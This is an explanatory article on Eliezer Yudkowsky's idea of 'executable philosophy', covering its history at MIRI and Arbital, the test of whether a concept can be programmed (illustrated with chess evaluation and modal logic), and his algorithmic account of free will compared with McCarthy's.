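# Executable philosophy: the view that AI alignment needs philosophy precise enough to program, and finished in time

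## What executable philosophy is and where it came from

Executable philosophy is philosophy done to help build artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term for philosophy whose concepts can go into a computer program and whose answers come within years or decades. It addresses old subjects such as free will, goodness and rational choice, and is intended for people who have to build a machine that will act on whatever answers they give it.

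AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including when the systems become very capable. It raises philosophical questions because people can partly understand an instruction like "Do what is good for people" without defining "good", but a programmer needs a definition. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines much smarter than humans, uses hedonism as an example, the theory that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Even if hedonism is right, a machine acting on it would still have to decide how to weigh a pleasure's intensity against its duration, whether pains and pleasures cancel out, and whether two exact copies of a happy brain state count twice. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any one of these questions could be catastrophic.

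### Yudkowsky, MIRI and Arbital

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its early goal was "Friendly AI", capitalized as a technical term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave a fuller list of goals in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). A Friendly AI should be powerful enough to end suffering and protect people from natural catastrophes. It should leave room for moral progress instead of fixing today's values in place, and it should stay beneficent while rewriting its own core algorithms. Researchers now mostly say "aligned AI" for roughly the same thing. Much of MIRI's technical work was in agent foundations,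 the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and keep its goals. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

Yudkowsky set out the stance on a website called Arbital. Alexei Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls that Yudkowsky pitched the project to him in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts at organising knowledge online, found that many had failed, and declined. In January 2015 he changed his mind and began writing the code. Yudkowsky's 55-page plan was to build a better Wikipedia first, then a place for debate, then ratings for pages and people. AI safety was meant to be the main topic, though the team later turned to mathematics in the hope of reaching more people. MIRI got a private version at the end of 2015, but most of its staff took many months to start using it. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and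 between 50 and 200 readers a day.

The Arbital project stopped in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to the site. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) estimates that Yudkowsky himself wrote about a quarter of a million words of the material.

Arbital listed its page *Executable philosophy* under AI alignment, which the site defined as the task of building AI systems "such that running them is a good idea" and called a great problem for civilisation. The page ends with a placeholder for a tutorial on "finishable philosophy", with free will as the worked example and "Why does anything exist?" as a possible homework problem. The copy on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for alignment researchers, was last edited on 7 June 2016.

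### Two senses of one word

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Executable philosophy*, uses "executable" in two senses and wants both.

Part of the idea comes from computing. Yudkowsky asks for analyses that are "effective" in the sense of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 worked out what it means for a procedure to be fully mechanical. An effective procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of exact steps that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and no insight. A computer program is an algorithm written so that a machine can run it. By extension, an effective concept is one specified well enough that a procedure could apply it. "Prime number" is effective because we can test any whole number above 1 by dividing it by every smaller whole number above 1 and checking for a remainder of zero. So far, nobody has specified "a life well lived" that precisely. Yudkowsky's own example is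 the "goodness" of a chess move, which a programmer can't use until somebody can compute it.

The other sense comes from business, where people credit a start-up with good execution. In this sense, the method has to yield adequate answers within years or decades, because someone whose machine will be running in twenty years can't use an account of goodness that philosophers will take four hundred years to agree on.

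These demands can conflict. Exactness takes time, and a person in a hurry will want to treat the part of the problem that can already be computed as the whole problem. Yudkowsky warns against this, calling it greedy reductionism, a term the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined in the 1990s. So the word "adequate" matters in the second demand, but it is hard to apply, because nobody has a test that distinguishes an adequate answer about goodness from a merely computable one.

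From the two senses Yudkowsky draws a set of working rules:

- Take reductionism as settled, and ask which reduction is correct instead of whether to reduce at all.
- Recast philosophical questions as parts of the question of how to design an AI.
- When a question is confusing, look for the algorithm in the human mind that produces the confusion.
- Do not be put off by how long a problem has stayed open.

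Reductionism is the view that everything, including minds, consists of simple physical parts that follow uniform laws. Yudkowsky holds that physics has established this more firmly than philosophy could establish any argument against it, so a project with a time limit should stop debating it. Accepting reductionism is not a reason to accept any particular reduction, and Yudkowsky adds that most theories of a purely natural universe will still be wrong.

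A reader on Arbital objected to the rule about recasting questions, asking how one would translate "Are there unverifiable truths?" into a question about AI, or the question of when one thing is a part of another. Yudkowsky applies the rule only to "most" of the issues "worth pursuing". A defender could therefore say that the question about parts does translate, since a machine has to represent objects and their parts somehow, and that the one about unverifiable truths isn't worth the time. But then the rule would exclude some questions as well as translate others, and anyone who cares about the excluded questions will want a separate argument for dropping them. Yudkowsky also thinks the recasting improves philosophy even for people who only want the philosophy.

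The rules are most practical when applied to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Philosophers have disagreed about the basics of metaethics for a very long time, and an engineer who wants a machine to do good cannot wait for them to finish. Yudkowsky proposes starting with the question of what algorithm would compute goodness.

### From the 2008 posts to the 2016 page

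Nearly all of these ideas are older than the term "executable philosophy". Yudkowsky cites his Reductionism Sequence, a series of blog posts from 2008, as an earlier guide to some of them. He published the posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, in the middle of a long run of writing about minds, morality and AI.

The sharpest statement from that year is *Against Modal Logics* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 27 August. Modal logics are formal languages with symbols for "possibly" and "necessarily". Yudkowsky objects that such a symbol stands for some unknown algorithm in the philosopher's brain and leaves that algorithm unexamined. Someone who analyses "could" as "the set of realisable worlds", for example, still has to explain "realisable". This doesn't help an AI builder. The machine will be made only of actual parts, so if it is to reason about what might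 happen, somebody has to know what that reasoning consists of and why it works in a world that contains only actual things.

In the same post, Yudkowsky is also impatient with philosophy. He says it collects positions and arguments without resolving them, and is too slow for someone who must pick an answer, build it, and then learn, perhaps fatally, whether it was right. So both senses of "executable" were in place eight years before the page that named them. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could do better, he should show it, and show a tradition that could carry on without him. Yudkowsky answered that his blog posts would form a large part of how he would start one, though he would want to formalise them and publish them in journals.

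Muehlhauser (2011) took up the theme in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, written that March, when he was a philosophy blogger and not yet MIRI's director. He agreed with Yudkowsky about most academic philosophy, and said he had spent thousands of hours in its literature. The central item on his list of advice was that philosophers should think like cognitive scientists and AI programmers. He argued that AI "keeps you honest" because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. He also complained that Yudkowsky's best ideas were scattered over hundreds of blog posts in a private vocabulary, and wanted short papers with standard terms and proper citations.

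Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI described a research path based on this attitude. Work on a problem begins as philosophy, becomes mathematics when the ideas are precise enough, and ends as engineering. His example is causation, which philosophers had puzzled over for centuries. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found the mathematics for inferring some causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then put it into software. Muehlhauser placed each sub-problem of Friendly AI somewhere along the same path, and warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering.

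He closed with the phrase "philosophy with a deadline", which he credited to Bostrom. It was evidently in circulation before *Superintelligence* came out the next year. In a section of the book with that title, Bostrom argues that thinkers should prioritize the problems that need solving before machines overtake human intelligence. Bostrom uses the deadline to choose among problems, and Yudkowsky's 2016 page also uses it to choose a method. That second use, the name and the compact list of rules are most of what the page added to the 2008 posts.

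### Relatives outside this circle

Other people had been saying similar things for decades, several of them inside academic philosophy. Aaron Sloman (1978), in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, predicted that within a few years any philosopher ignorant of the main developments in AI could fairly be accused of professional incompetence. The forecast was far too early, but the programme behind it resembles executable philosophy. In an abstract for an updated edition, Sloman (2019) says the book tried to show how building, testing and debugging complex computational models could do philosophical work. Sloman (1995), in *A Philosophical Encounter*, also observed that most AI researchers thought philosophy irrelevant to their work, with John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, among the exceptions.

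Dennett came closest to the first sense of "executable". In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he described most AI projects as thought experiments with the extra constraint that the model has to run on a computer. He said this constraint replaces some of the hand-waving in an ordinary thought experiment, but "not all", which makes his claim weaker than Muehlhauser's and easier to believe. His best evidence was the frame problem, which philosophers had missed. Plato compared knowledge to birds in an aviary, which a man may own without having any of them in his hand. People who tried to program a machine with a large store of facts discovered how hard it is to retrieve the right one at the right moment. Dennett counted this as AI's best contribution to philosophy up to then.

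Yudkowsky's view differs from Dennett's, though, on how far ideas can be tested by building them. For Dennett, the great merit of AI was that its ideas fail publicly. Programs constantly disappoint their authors, which a philosopher's thought experiments almost never do, and AI researchers answer armchair objections by building the thing to see whether it works. Alignment researchers of Yudkowsky's school can test toy versions, but they can't rely on this method for the case they care about most, because they fear that the first serious failure of a very capable AI would leave no chance to try again. For that case, they have to judge in advance whether an idea could be programmed and would do what they meant, so they lose much of the surprise that Dennett valued.

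Dennett later summed up the point as "AI makes Philosophy honest" at a 2006 conference in Laval. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* quotes him in support of machine ethics, a field that tries to build ethical decision-making into computers. It argues that an ethical theory has to become precise enough to program, and that trying to make it so may expose gaps in existing theories or lead to new ones. This is very close to Yudkowsky's question about computing goodness, though machine ethics pursues it through cooperation between ethicists and AI researchers.

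In 2008, Yudkowsky recommended *Good and Real* (2006) as the kind of philosophy he needed. It was written by Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who had turned to philosophy and had worked with Dennett at Tufts University. When an idea is puzzling, Drescher asks what cognitive algorithm would make it seem puzzling from the inside. Yudkowsky had read only part of the first chapter when he recommended the book. He had stopped because the thinking was so close to his own that he wanted to write down his version before Drescher's wording influenced it.

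## The requirement that a concept can be programmed

Yudkowsky asks that a programmer be able to turn every term of an analysis into code. An account of goodness can use the word "better" only if its author can also say how to compute it. Otherwise the author has only replaced one word nobody can program with another.

Programmers would ask whether the concept compiles. Compiling a program translates it into instructions that a machine can carry out, and it fails if the program uses a name that nobody has defined. English has no such check, so people often discover that a sensible-sounding sentence was confused only when they try to write it as code.

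### Good moves and better moves

Yudkowsky illustrates this with computer chess, imagined in the time of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in an 1836 essay that no machine could play the game. He suggests that philosophers working in the modern style would have treated the goodness of a chess move as a basic property and written papers on how it relates to controlling the centre of the board. A twenty-page paper explaining good moves as those that are better than other moves would not have helped anyone write a chess program.

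Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Angry Atoms* sketches what a real game-playing program does. The program lists each move it could make, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, as far ahead as it can. It scores the last positions it reaches by a simple rule, such as counting the pieces, and works backwards to the present using a rule called minimax. Minimax assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move gets the score of that reply.

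Suppose you have two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the program searches no further. It counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

| Your move | After one reply | After the other reply | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 (a knight ahead) | −5 (a rook behind) | −5 |
| B | +1 (a pawn ahead) | 0 (level) | 0 |

The program plays B because 0 is more than −5. Move A leads to the best position in the table, but only if the opponent blunders.

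The program could instead use the essay's definition, that a good move is one that is better than the alternatives. To determine whether A is good, the program has to determine whether A is better than B. If the essay doesn't define "better", the programmer has nothing to write for that comparison, and the program can't make a move. If the essay adds that the better move is the one with more goodness, the program again has to determine how good A is, so it loops forever without making a move.

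It is fine to explain one value by another. Minimax calculates the value of a position from the values of later positions, but this chain of values ends in something the program can count. "Good means better than the alternatives" could also be programmed if somebody supplied a rule for "better", such as minimax.

A programmer can find the gap without running any code. *Unbounded analysis*, another Arbital page, describes a hypothetical programmer who writes the code to read the players' moves and draw the board, and fills in random numbers for the goodness of each move until there is time to do that part properly. The programmer can't finish that part, and only then realises that "the ideal goodness of a chess move" never specified anything. Someone who has learned what this kind of failure feels like could have discovered this at a whiteboard, before writing the code to draw the board,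 by asking "Can I write code yet?"

Trying to write a concept as a program on a whiteboard is useful to alignment researchers, who can't rely on running the real system to see what goes wrong. But the exercise can only reveal missing definitions, so a complete definition of the wrong thing would go unnoticed.

### Mistaking one computable part for the whole

Suppose a chess program scores positions by material alone and looks only one move ahead. Its queen can capture a pawn that another pawn defends. The capture would put the program one point up, while a move that captures nothing would leave it level, so it captures. The opponent then takes the queen, and the program is eight points down.

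Looking one reply further would prevent that blunder, but counting captured pieces would still leave out the purpose of the game. A program that only counts captured pieces would take a free rook instead of an immediate checkmate.

Scoring a chess position by centre control works no better. We could count our pieces that occupy or attack the four central squares and subtract the opponent's count. This rule is easy to program, but the program would move a knight to the middle of the board instead of giving checkmate at the edge.

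Every term in both programs compiles, but Yudkowsky would call either one greedy reductionism if someone offered it as a complete account of goodness in chess. So although the compile test can show that an analysis is unfinished, an analysis can pass it and still be wrong.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, avoided this mistake in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He proposed a score in which material is one of several factors.

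Each player gets points for pieces, at the values given above, plus a tenth of a point for every legal move available. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point. The king counts for 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a pawn ahead but has two isolated pawns to Black's none, and five fewer legal moves, the score is 1 − 1 − 0.5, or −0.5, and Black has the slightly better position.

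Shannon called the half point and the tenth of a point rough estimates and said the formula should include many more terms. He thought a player could probably find counterexamples to any principle of chess. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, because a count taken halfway through an exchange of queens is meaningless.

He could be this relaxed because he had an exact definition of what he was approximating. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A machine could in principle find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Every line does end, because the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Someone who had only a rough measure, such as centre control, would have no exact definition to check it against.

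Even the exact definition leaves out part of what players mean by a good move. It has only three values (win, draw and loss), so in a drawn position all moves that keep the draw are equally good, even if one is much harder for a human opponent to answer. Shannon described how a game between two perfect players would go: they would look at the board, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. A programmer therefore has to decide whether "good" means good against a perfect opponent or a fallible one. Trying to write the code makes the need for this decision obvious, but doesn't determine which meaning to choose.

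Chess players agree on what winning is, so they soon notice a bad scoring rule. Nobody has a comparably clear test for a good life, so a greedy reduction of goodness would be much harder to detect.

### Bouncing off a problem

In his 2008 post against modal logics, Yudkowsky describes how his attempts at reduction usually fail. He "bounces", replacing a term with a new one that is just as mysterious, such as "realisable" for "could". The other symbols around the new term make the result look formal. He thinks philosophers do this constantly and publish the results as modal logics.

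In modal logic, a box means "necessarily" and a diamond means "possibly". Each symbol can be defined using the other, since something is necessary if its opposite isn't possible. Armstrong (2012) recalls in the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of impossible worlds?* that the early modal logicians had rules for manipulating these symbols but no account of what the symbols meant. The philosopher Saul Kripke supplied one using possible worlds.

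Suppose somebody tosses a coin and covers it. There are two worlds, one where the coin shows heads and one where it shows tails. We can't tell which we are in, so Kripke's scheme treats both as "accessible" from either one. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one accessible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. "The coin shows heads" is then possible in both worlds, even the one where it landed tails, and necessary in neither. "The coin shows heads or tails" is necessary in both.

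A beginner could program this using a list of worlds, a table of which worlds are accessible from which, and a record of what is true in each. Yudkowsky's complaint is about where the list and the table come from. When a commenter told him that Kripke had shown possible worlds to be nothing more than states of information, he replied that he still couldn't write an AI until he knew how a mind in the one actual world represents the others. He also asked whether any possible world contains zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no conscious experience. Philosophers disagree, and Kripke's rules work equally well whether or not the list includes such a world.

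The same gap is easier to see in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had gone differently. In Armstrong's simplified version, "If the Titanic hadn't hit an iceberg, it wouldn't have sunk" is true if the ship stays afloat in the closest world to ours where it misses the iceberg. The answer depends on how we measure the distance between worlds, which Armstrong says is an unsolved problem. He still counts the theory as progress, because it replaces an unsolved informal problem with an unsolved formal one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, replied with an objection that is milder than Yudkowsky's but harder to answer. Dai argued that the new problem isn't formal either, because it includes no criterion for a correct measure of distance, but was willing to call the theory one possible way to solve the original problem.

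AI researchers can bounce off a problem too. *Unbounded analysis* describes a machine that chooses its actions to maximise a reward signal. Researchers know how to write such a program for a computer with unlimited power, provided that a barrier separates the machine from its surroundings and lets through only what it senses and what it does. Without the barrier, the machine could drop an anvil on its own head. When that page was published, nobody knew how to write a program that takes such accidents into account, even with unlimited computing power. A researcher might get round this by adding a term to the formula for the value of everything an action does to the machine itself, which makes the formula look complete even though nobody can compute the term. If the paper was very easy to write, that is one warning sign that the researcher has done this.

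### The dispute over modal logic

Muehlhauser noted in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* that Yudkowsky's post was "pretty controversial" on LessWrong. Several readers thought Yudkowsky had attacked a useful branch of mathematics because he disliked how some philosophers used it.

Engineers routinely use modal logics to check hardware and software. For them, a "world" is a state that the machine can be in, and one state is accessible from another if the machine can get there. For a controller of two sets of traffic lights at a crossing, "Necessarily, the lights are not both green" means that the controller can never get from its starting state to one where both are green. A program can check this by following every change of state that the controller allows. This replaces the unexplained term "realisable" with "reachable by following these instructions", which a program can compute.

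One LessWrong commenter used dynamic logic, a modal logic about what holds after a program has run, in research on program analysis. The commenter could mechanically translate any statement in it into ordinary logic without modal symbols, but rarely did, because the modal version was clearer. The commenter's rule was that you may use any operator if you can define its meaning without using that operator. Dynamic logic satisfies this rule, which is the same as the compile test.

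So the charge of bouncing applies to people who use the box and the diamond without saying what the worlds are, not to modal logic in general. Yudkowsky seems to accept something like this. He later contrasted the logic he had objected to with the "highly useful and precise" view of logic he found in mathematics, and MIRI's researchers went on to use a modal logic in which the box means "provable".

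Another reply is that a formal system can be useful before anybody has analysed its basic terms. The commenter gRR argued under Armstrong's post that modal logic describes how possibility and necessity behave without trying to explain what they are, and that any explanation of them will have to fit that description. A second commenter, TheOtherDave, accepted treating something as a black box for the time being, but objected to people who then say that no other kind of understanding matters.

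The best example for this side is Judea Pearl's work on causation, which Yudkowsky himself names as the kind of reduction AI builders need. Jonathan Livengood, another commenter on Armstrong's post, said that Pearl had proved his calculus equivalent to Lewis's approach to counterfactuals, which relies on an unexplained distance between worlds. If that is right, Lewis had found much of the correct structure before anyone could compute with it. Pearl's method starts from a diagram of what causes what, which a program can use to work out which facts to change and which to keep when it supposes that the ship missed the iceberg. Lewis didn't specify how to do that, and a builder needs to know. Still, Livengood's point makes Yudkowsky look too quick to dismiss work that stops short of an algorithm.

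gRR also objected that "precisely the same argument" would work against probability theory. The standard axioms say that probabilities are never negative, that they add up to 1 over all the possible outcomes, and that the probability of either of two exclusive outcomes is the sum of their separate probabilities. Tell the theory that each face of a die has a probability of 1/6, and it tells you that an even number has a probability of 1/2. Tell it that the six has a probability of 1/2 and every other face 1/10, and the answer becomes 7/10. It doesn't tell you which die you are holding, or what a probability is. Yet Yudkowsky considers probability theory one of the great successes in reducing a mental notion to mathematics.

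He could answer that probability theory also includes a rule for revising the numbers as evidence comes in, so a program that starts with the wrong numbers can improve them. The basic logic of box and diamond has no such rule. The rule makes probability theory more useful, but the theory's basic terms are no better analysed.

A concept can be programmed even if no AI needs it, and by 2012 Yudkowsky was asking about usefulness. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he asked what all this apparatus does, what goal it serves, and which real-world task an AI couldn't perform without it. Livengood listed topics that people had studied with modal logics, including knowledge, moral obligation, tense and action, but found the question about AI much harder because some other method might do each of those jobs.

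### What "can be programmed" means

People can mean three different things when they say that a program could use a concept. They can mean that a suitable program exists, even if nobody ever finds it. They can mean that somebody knows how to write the program. Or they can mean that somebody could supply the time and computing power needed to run it.

Requiring only that a program exist is far too easy a standard. Either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, but we don't know which. In the same sense, a chess program already existed in 1836, when Poe argued that there couldn't be one. The standard would rule out problems that no procedure can solve. For example, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula of a basic system of logic,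 whether the formula is provable. But it would rule out hardly any concept that matters here. Yudkowsky assumes that human thought is computable, so for any concept that people manage to apply, including "a life well lived", some program would apply it as they do.

Yudkowsky must mean that somebody knows how to program the concept. He says that the terms of an analysis should be useful in writing programs, and that you can't explain goodness in terms of "better" unless you can compute "better". On this reading, the test rules out "better" in the circular essay, "realisable" in the analysis of "could", and, until someone supplies a measure, Lewis's distance between worlds.

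His appeal to Turing supports the same conclusion. The definition of an effective method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) requires that the clerk with pencil and paper be able to follow it "in practice or in principle". The entry's example is the truth table, which tests whether a formula is true in every case by listing every combination of true and false for its parts. A formula with three parts needs 8 rows, one with thirty needs more than a billion, and one with a hundred needs about 10³⁰. The method is still effective for the largest of these, because we know exactly what to do on every row.

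"Knows how to write" shouldn't mean "knows today", because the test would then forbid work on goodness. *Unbounded analysis* allows for a stage at which people can only talk about a mysterious quantity and try to work out its properties, as long as they remember that their symbol stands for something they are confused about. "Write" also has to be read loosely for modern chess programs that learn how to score positions, because the programmer writes only the learning procedure.

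Requiring a program that is practical to run would be much stricter, and would exclude Shannon's exact solution to chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million of these games a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His own figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.) The requirement would also exclude much of MIRI's mathematics of ideal agents.

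*Unbounded analysis* argues against being this strict, with Poe as its example. Poe thought that gears could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, and that they couldn't play chess because no move follows necessarily from a position. He needed the idea that a machine could search through all the moves, and a faster machine wouldn't have given him that. He would have seen it more easily in Shannon's outline than in the code of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you are confused about what the work is, and worrying about speed only adds complications.

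The drawback of this, according to the same page, is that nobody can run a program that needs an impossibly large computer, so mistakes that a test run would have exposed are more likely to survive. Knowing how to write the program also may not lead to answers within years or decades, which is Yudkowsky's other demand. Deep Blue's victory came 47 years after Shannon's exact solution and required several new ideas as well as faster machines.

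## Asking which mental process makes a question puzzling

Philosophers have traditionally asked whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A programmer can't do much with that question while people disagree about what free will is. Yudkowsky instead asks what algorithm, running in a human brain, feels from the inside like free will.

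Yudkowsky prefers this question because it must have an answer. The words "free will" may not refer to anything coherent, in which case nobody will ever discover whether free will is compatible with determinism. But people certainly feel puzzled, so some process in their brains must be causing that. He had already made this point in March 2008 in *Righting a Wrong Question*, where he replaced "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", which has an answer even if nobody has free will.

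A commenter on *Righting a Wrong Question* asked who had guaranteed that the question of why someone holds a belief has an answer. The guarantee depends on reductionism. If thoughts are physical processes that follow laws, beliefs have causes like everything else. Readers who reject that premise have no reason to accept the guarantee. Even if an answer exists, finding it could take much longer than the years or decades Yudkowsky allows.

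### Dissolving a question

Yudkowsky uses "dissolving a question" to mean explaining which mental process makes it seem puzzling, until the puzzle no longer arises. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), he complains that philosophers instead argue for "yes" or "no", define their terms more carefully, or prove that the question is meaningless. Any of these might succeed without explaining why people were puzzled.

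Yudkowsky's simplest example is the old argument about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Both sides agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, yet they still feel that they disagree about something. He explains this with a toy neural network in which a central unit for "sound" is connected to one unit for "the air vibrates" and another for "somebody hears it". The central unit is a useful shortcut because vibrations and hearing usually go together. In the deserted forest there is vibration without hearing, so the central unit has no settled value even after we have filled in all the facts. Yudkowsky thinks we experience that unsettled unit as an open question, though he says real brains are surely far more complicated.

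### A planner that could have acted differently

*Possibility and Could-ness*, which Yudkowsky posted on 14 June 2008, applies the method to free will. It starts from forward chaining, an old AI planning technique. The program begins with its present state and marks as "reachable" every state it knows how to reach from there, then every state it can reach from those, until it finds its goal. A driver in San Jose who knows the road to San Francisco, and the road from there to Berkeley, can mark Berkeley as reachable too. The program automatically marks its own actions as reachable, because without available actions it would have nothing to search.

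We can try this on a robot called Willy, from Reducing Suffering's *Why Free Will Is Not an Illusion*. Willy can greet the experimenter, feed a bunny or break a cookie jar. It predicts what each action would produce, multiplies that by a weight between 0 and 1, and takes the action with the highest score. The weights come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting number. Willy is therefore completely deterministic. Suppose that one run goes like this:

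| Action | Mark | Predicted result | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the experimenter | reachable | 1 greeting | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feed the bunny | reachable | 2 bunny smiles | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Break the cookie jar | reachable | 1 smashing noise | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Willy feeds the bunny, and its starting number made that inevitable. But it had to treat all three actions as available in order to compare them, and it couldn't determine which one it would choose until it had finished. Yudkowsky proposes that "could" is our word for the mark in the second column. "I could break the cookie jar" means that I have found an action that leads to a broken jar, and that I would get a broken jar if I wanted one enough to take that action.

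Planners also need a way to mark states they have ruled out. Yudkowsky gives the example of covering a board with dominoes. If the squares alternate between grey and yellow, each domino must cover one of each. A planner can therefore reject any board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares without trying any arrangements. The laws of physics similarly rule out plans such as powering a car with a perpetual motion machine.

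Suppose that Willy learns that its world is deterministic. It translates this as "all my actions except one are impossible" and tries to mark two actions as ruled out, but both already carry the mark "reachable". If Willy can report its marks but doesn't know what they are for, it will report that it couldn't have greeted the experimenter, because its world is deterministic, and yet that it plainly could have. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake. We don't experience the marks as part of our planning, so they seem to be facts about the world.

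Determinism doesn't conflict with marking an action "reachable", because "reachable" concerns what would happen if Willy chose the action, while determinism concerns which action he will choose. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who would never want to jump off a cliff could still jump, although it is physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky also warns that "could" has another meaning, which makes the confusion worse. People who say "I could have a heart attack at any time" are talking about probability, not about what they could do if they wanted. In the next post, *The Ultimate Source*, he traces the feeling of freedom to the "reachable" marks combined with not yet knowing what we will decide.

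To report any of this, Willy would also need access to its own marks, words for them, and a check for contradictions. Programmers know how to build all three, at least in a simple form, so the account of free will passes the compile test much more easily than most philosophy does.

### McCarthy's version

John McCarthy had worked out almost the same account a few years earlier. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into a stage that lists the possible actions with their consequences and a stage that picks one. In his notation, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent takes action a in situation s. This function doesn't specify which action the agent takes, so on its own it leaves the future open. McCarthy closes it by adding a rule for choosing:

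Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so the formulas imply that he takes the first. The calculation needs both results, although only one happens. McCarthy thought people feel they have free will because they can introspect on the stage at which they have listed their choices.

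McCarthy also noticed that a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every position in a table somebody prepared earlier can play exactly the same moves as one that looks ahead. This complicates Yudkowsky's claim that you can't write a decision algorithm that skips the alternatives and directly outputs the only action it can output. McCarthy thought that the program that looks ahead has free will and the one with the table doesn't. So on his account you can't tell whether something has free will just by watching what it does in familiar situations.

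New situations are more informative, so McCarthy designed an experiment for apes around them. An ape pulls a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf, and six adjustable baffles deflect it either to that ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without trial and error, it is probably predicting where the prize will go. If you accept McCarthy's definition of free will, a laboratory could use this experiment to investigate whether an animal has it.

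### Knowing when to stop

Yudkowsky doesn't count every scientific-sounding explanation of a feeling as a dissolution. For example, if hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and had more children, that would explain why evolution kept the feeling of free will, but not what happens in the brain of a person who has it or why it seems to conflict with determinism. In *How An Algorithm Feels*, Yudkowsky and Nesov likewise want a detailed walkthrough, not just the statement that "an algorithm does it."

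According to Yudkowsky, the work is finished when nothing about the question feels confusing any more. Even a vague dissatisfaction means something is still missing. As a more practical check, he asks whether we could write an AI that would be confused in the same way we are.

Feeling that you have finished with a question is weak evidence that you have. Yudkowsky says that when you're done you will know it, but admits that "the reverse implication does not hold", because people can be sure they have finished when they haven't. He thinks this is especially likely when they have just enjoyed refuting somebody. They might also have got bored.

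Some philosophical questions may also go on feeling puzzling after someone has explained them correctly, just as the two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. The philosopher François Kammerer discusses a possible case in *Can you believe it?*, which asks why people find it so hard to accept that consciousness might be an illusion. If the difficulty comes from the way introspection works, a correct explanation of consciousness could still leave people puzzled.

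Writing a confused AI is a better test because other people can inspect the program. But the program would show only one way to produce the confusion, and human brains might produce it differently. Yudkowsky argues from how planners work and what deciding feels like, and offers no experiments on people. His account of free will is a plausible hypothesis in cognitive science, but nobody has to accept it until psychologists have tested it.

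Yudkowsky's explanation also leaves a gap that matters to AI builders, because it may account for why we say "could" without explaining how an ideal planner should evaluate the things it could do. Willy has to work out what would happen if it greeted the experimenter, even though it is a deterministic program that is going to feed the bunny. MIRI's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes the difficulty of defining precisely what "would happen" if such a program chose an action that it isn't going to choose.

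### Whether this changes the subject

Much of Yudkowsky's conclusion is old. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true, and McCarthy placed his own theory in the tradition of John Locke and David Hume, who wrote in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. A lecture in the Gifford Archives presents the traditional defence as a reply to Samuel Johnson, who thought we simply know that our will is free. The defence distinguishes "liberty of spontaneity" (roughly, doing something because you want to) from "liberty of indifference", which requires that nothing in the past was sufficient to cause your action. We know from experience that we have liberty of spontaneity, which is compatible with determinism. But we can't feel the absence of a law of physics, so we can't know from experience whether we also have liberty of indifference.

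The idea that some questions need dissolving was not new either. Muehlhauser's *Philosophy* says that many followers of W. V. Quine, an American philosopher who wanted philosophy to be continuous with science, already knew this. Yudkowsky and McCarthy add a mechanism to the older compatibilist accounts. They identify which representation we mistake for a fact about the world and explain why any planner would need it.

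Incompatibilists reply that this changes the subject. They want to know whether a person could have acted differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Yudkowsky's "could" allows the person's wants to be different, and they already accept that different wants would lead to different actions.

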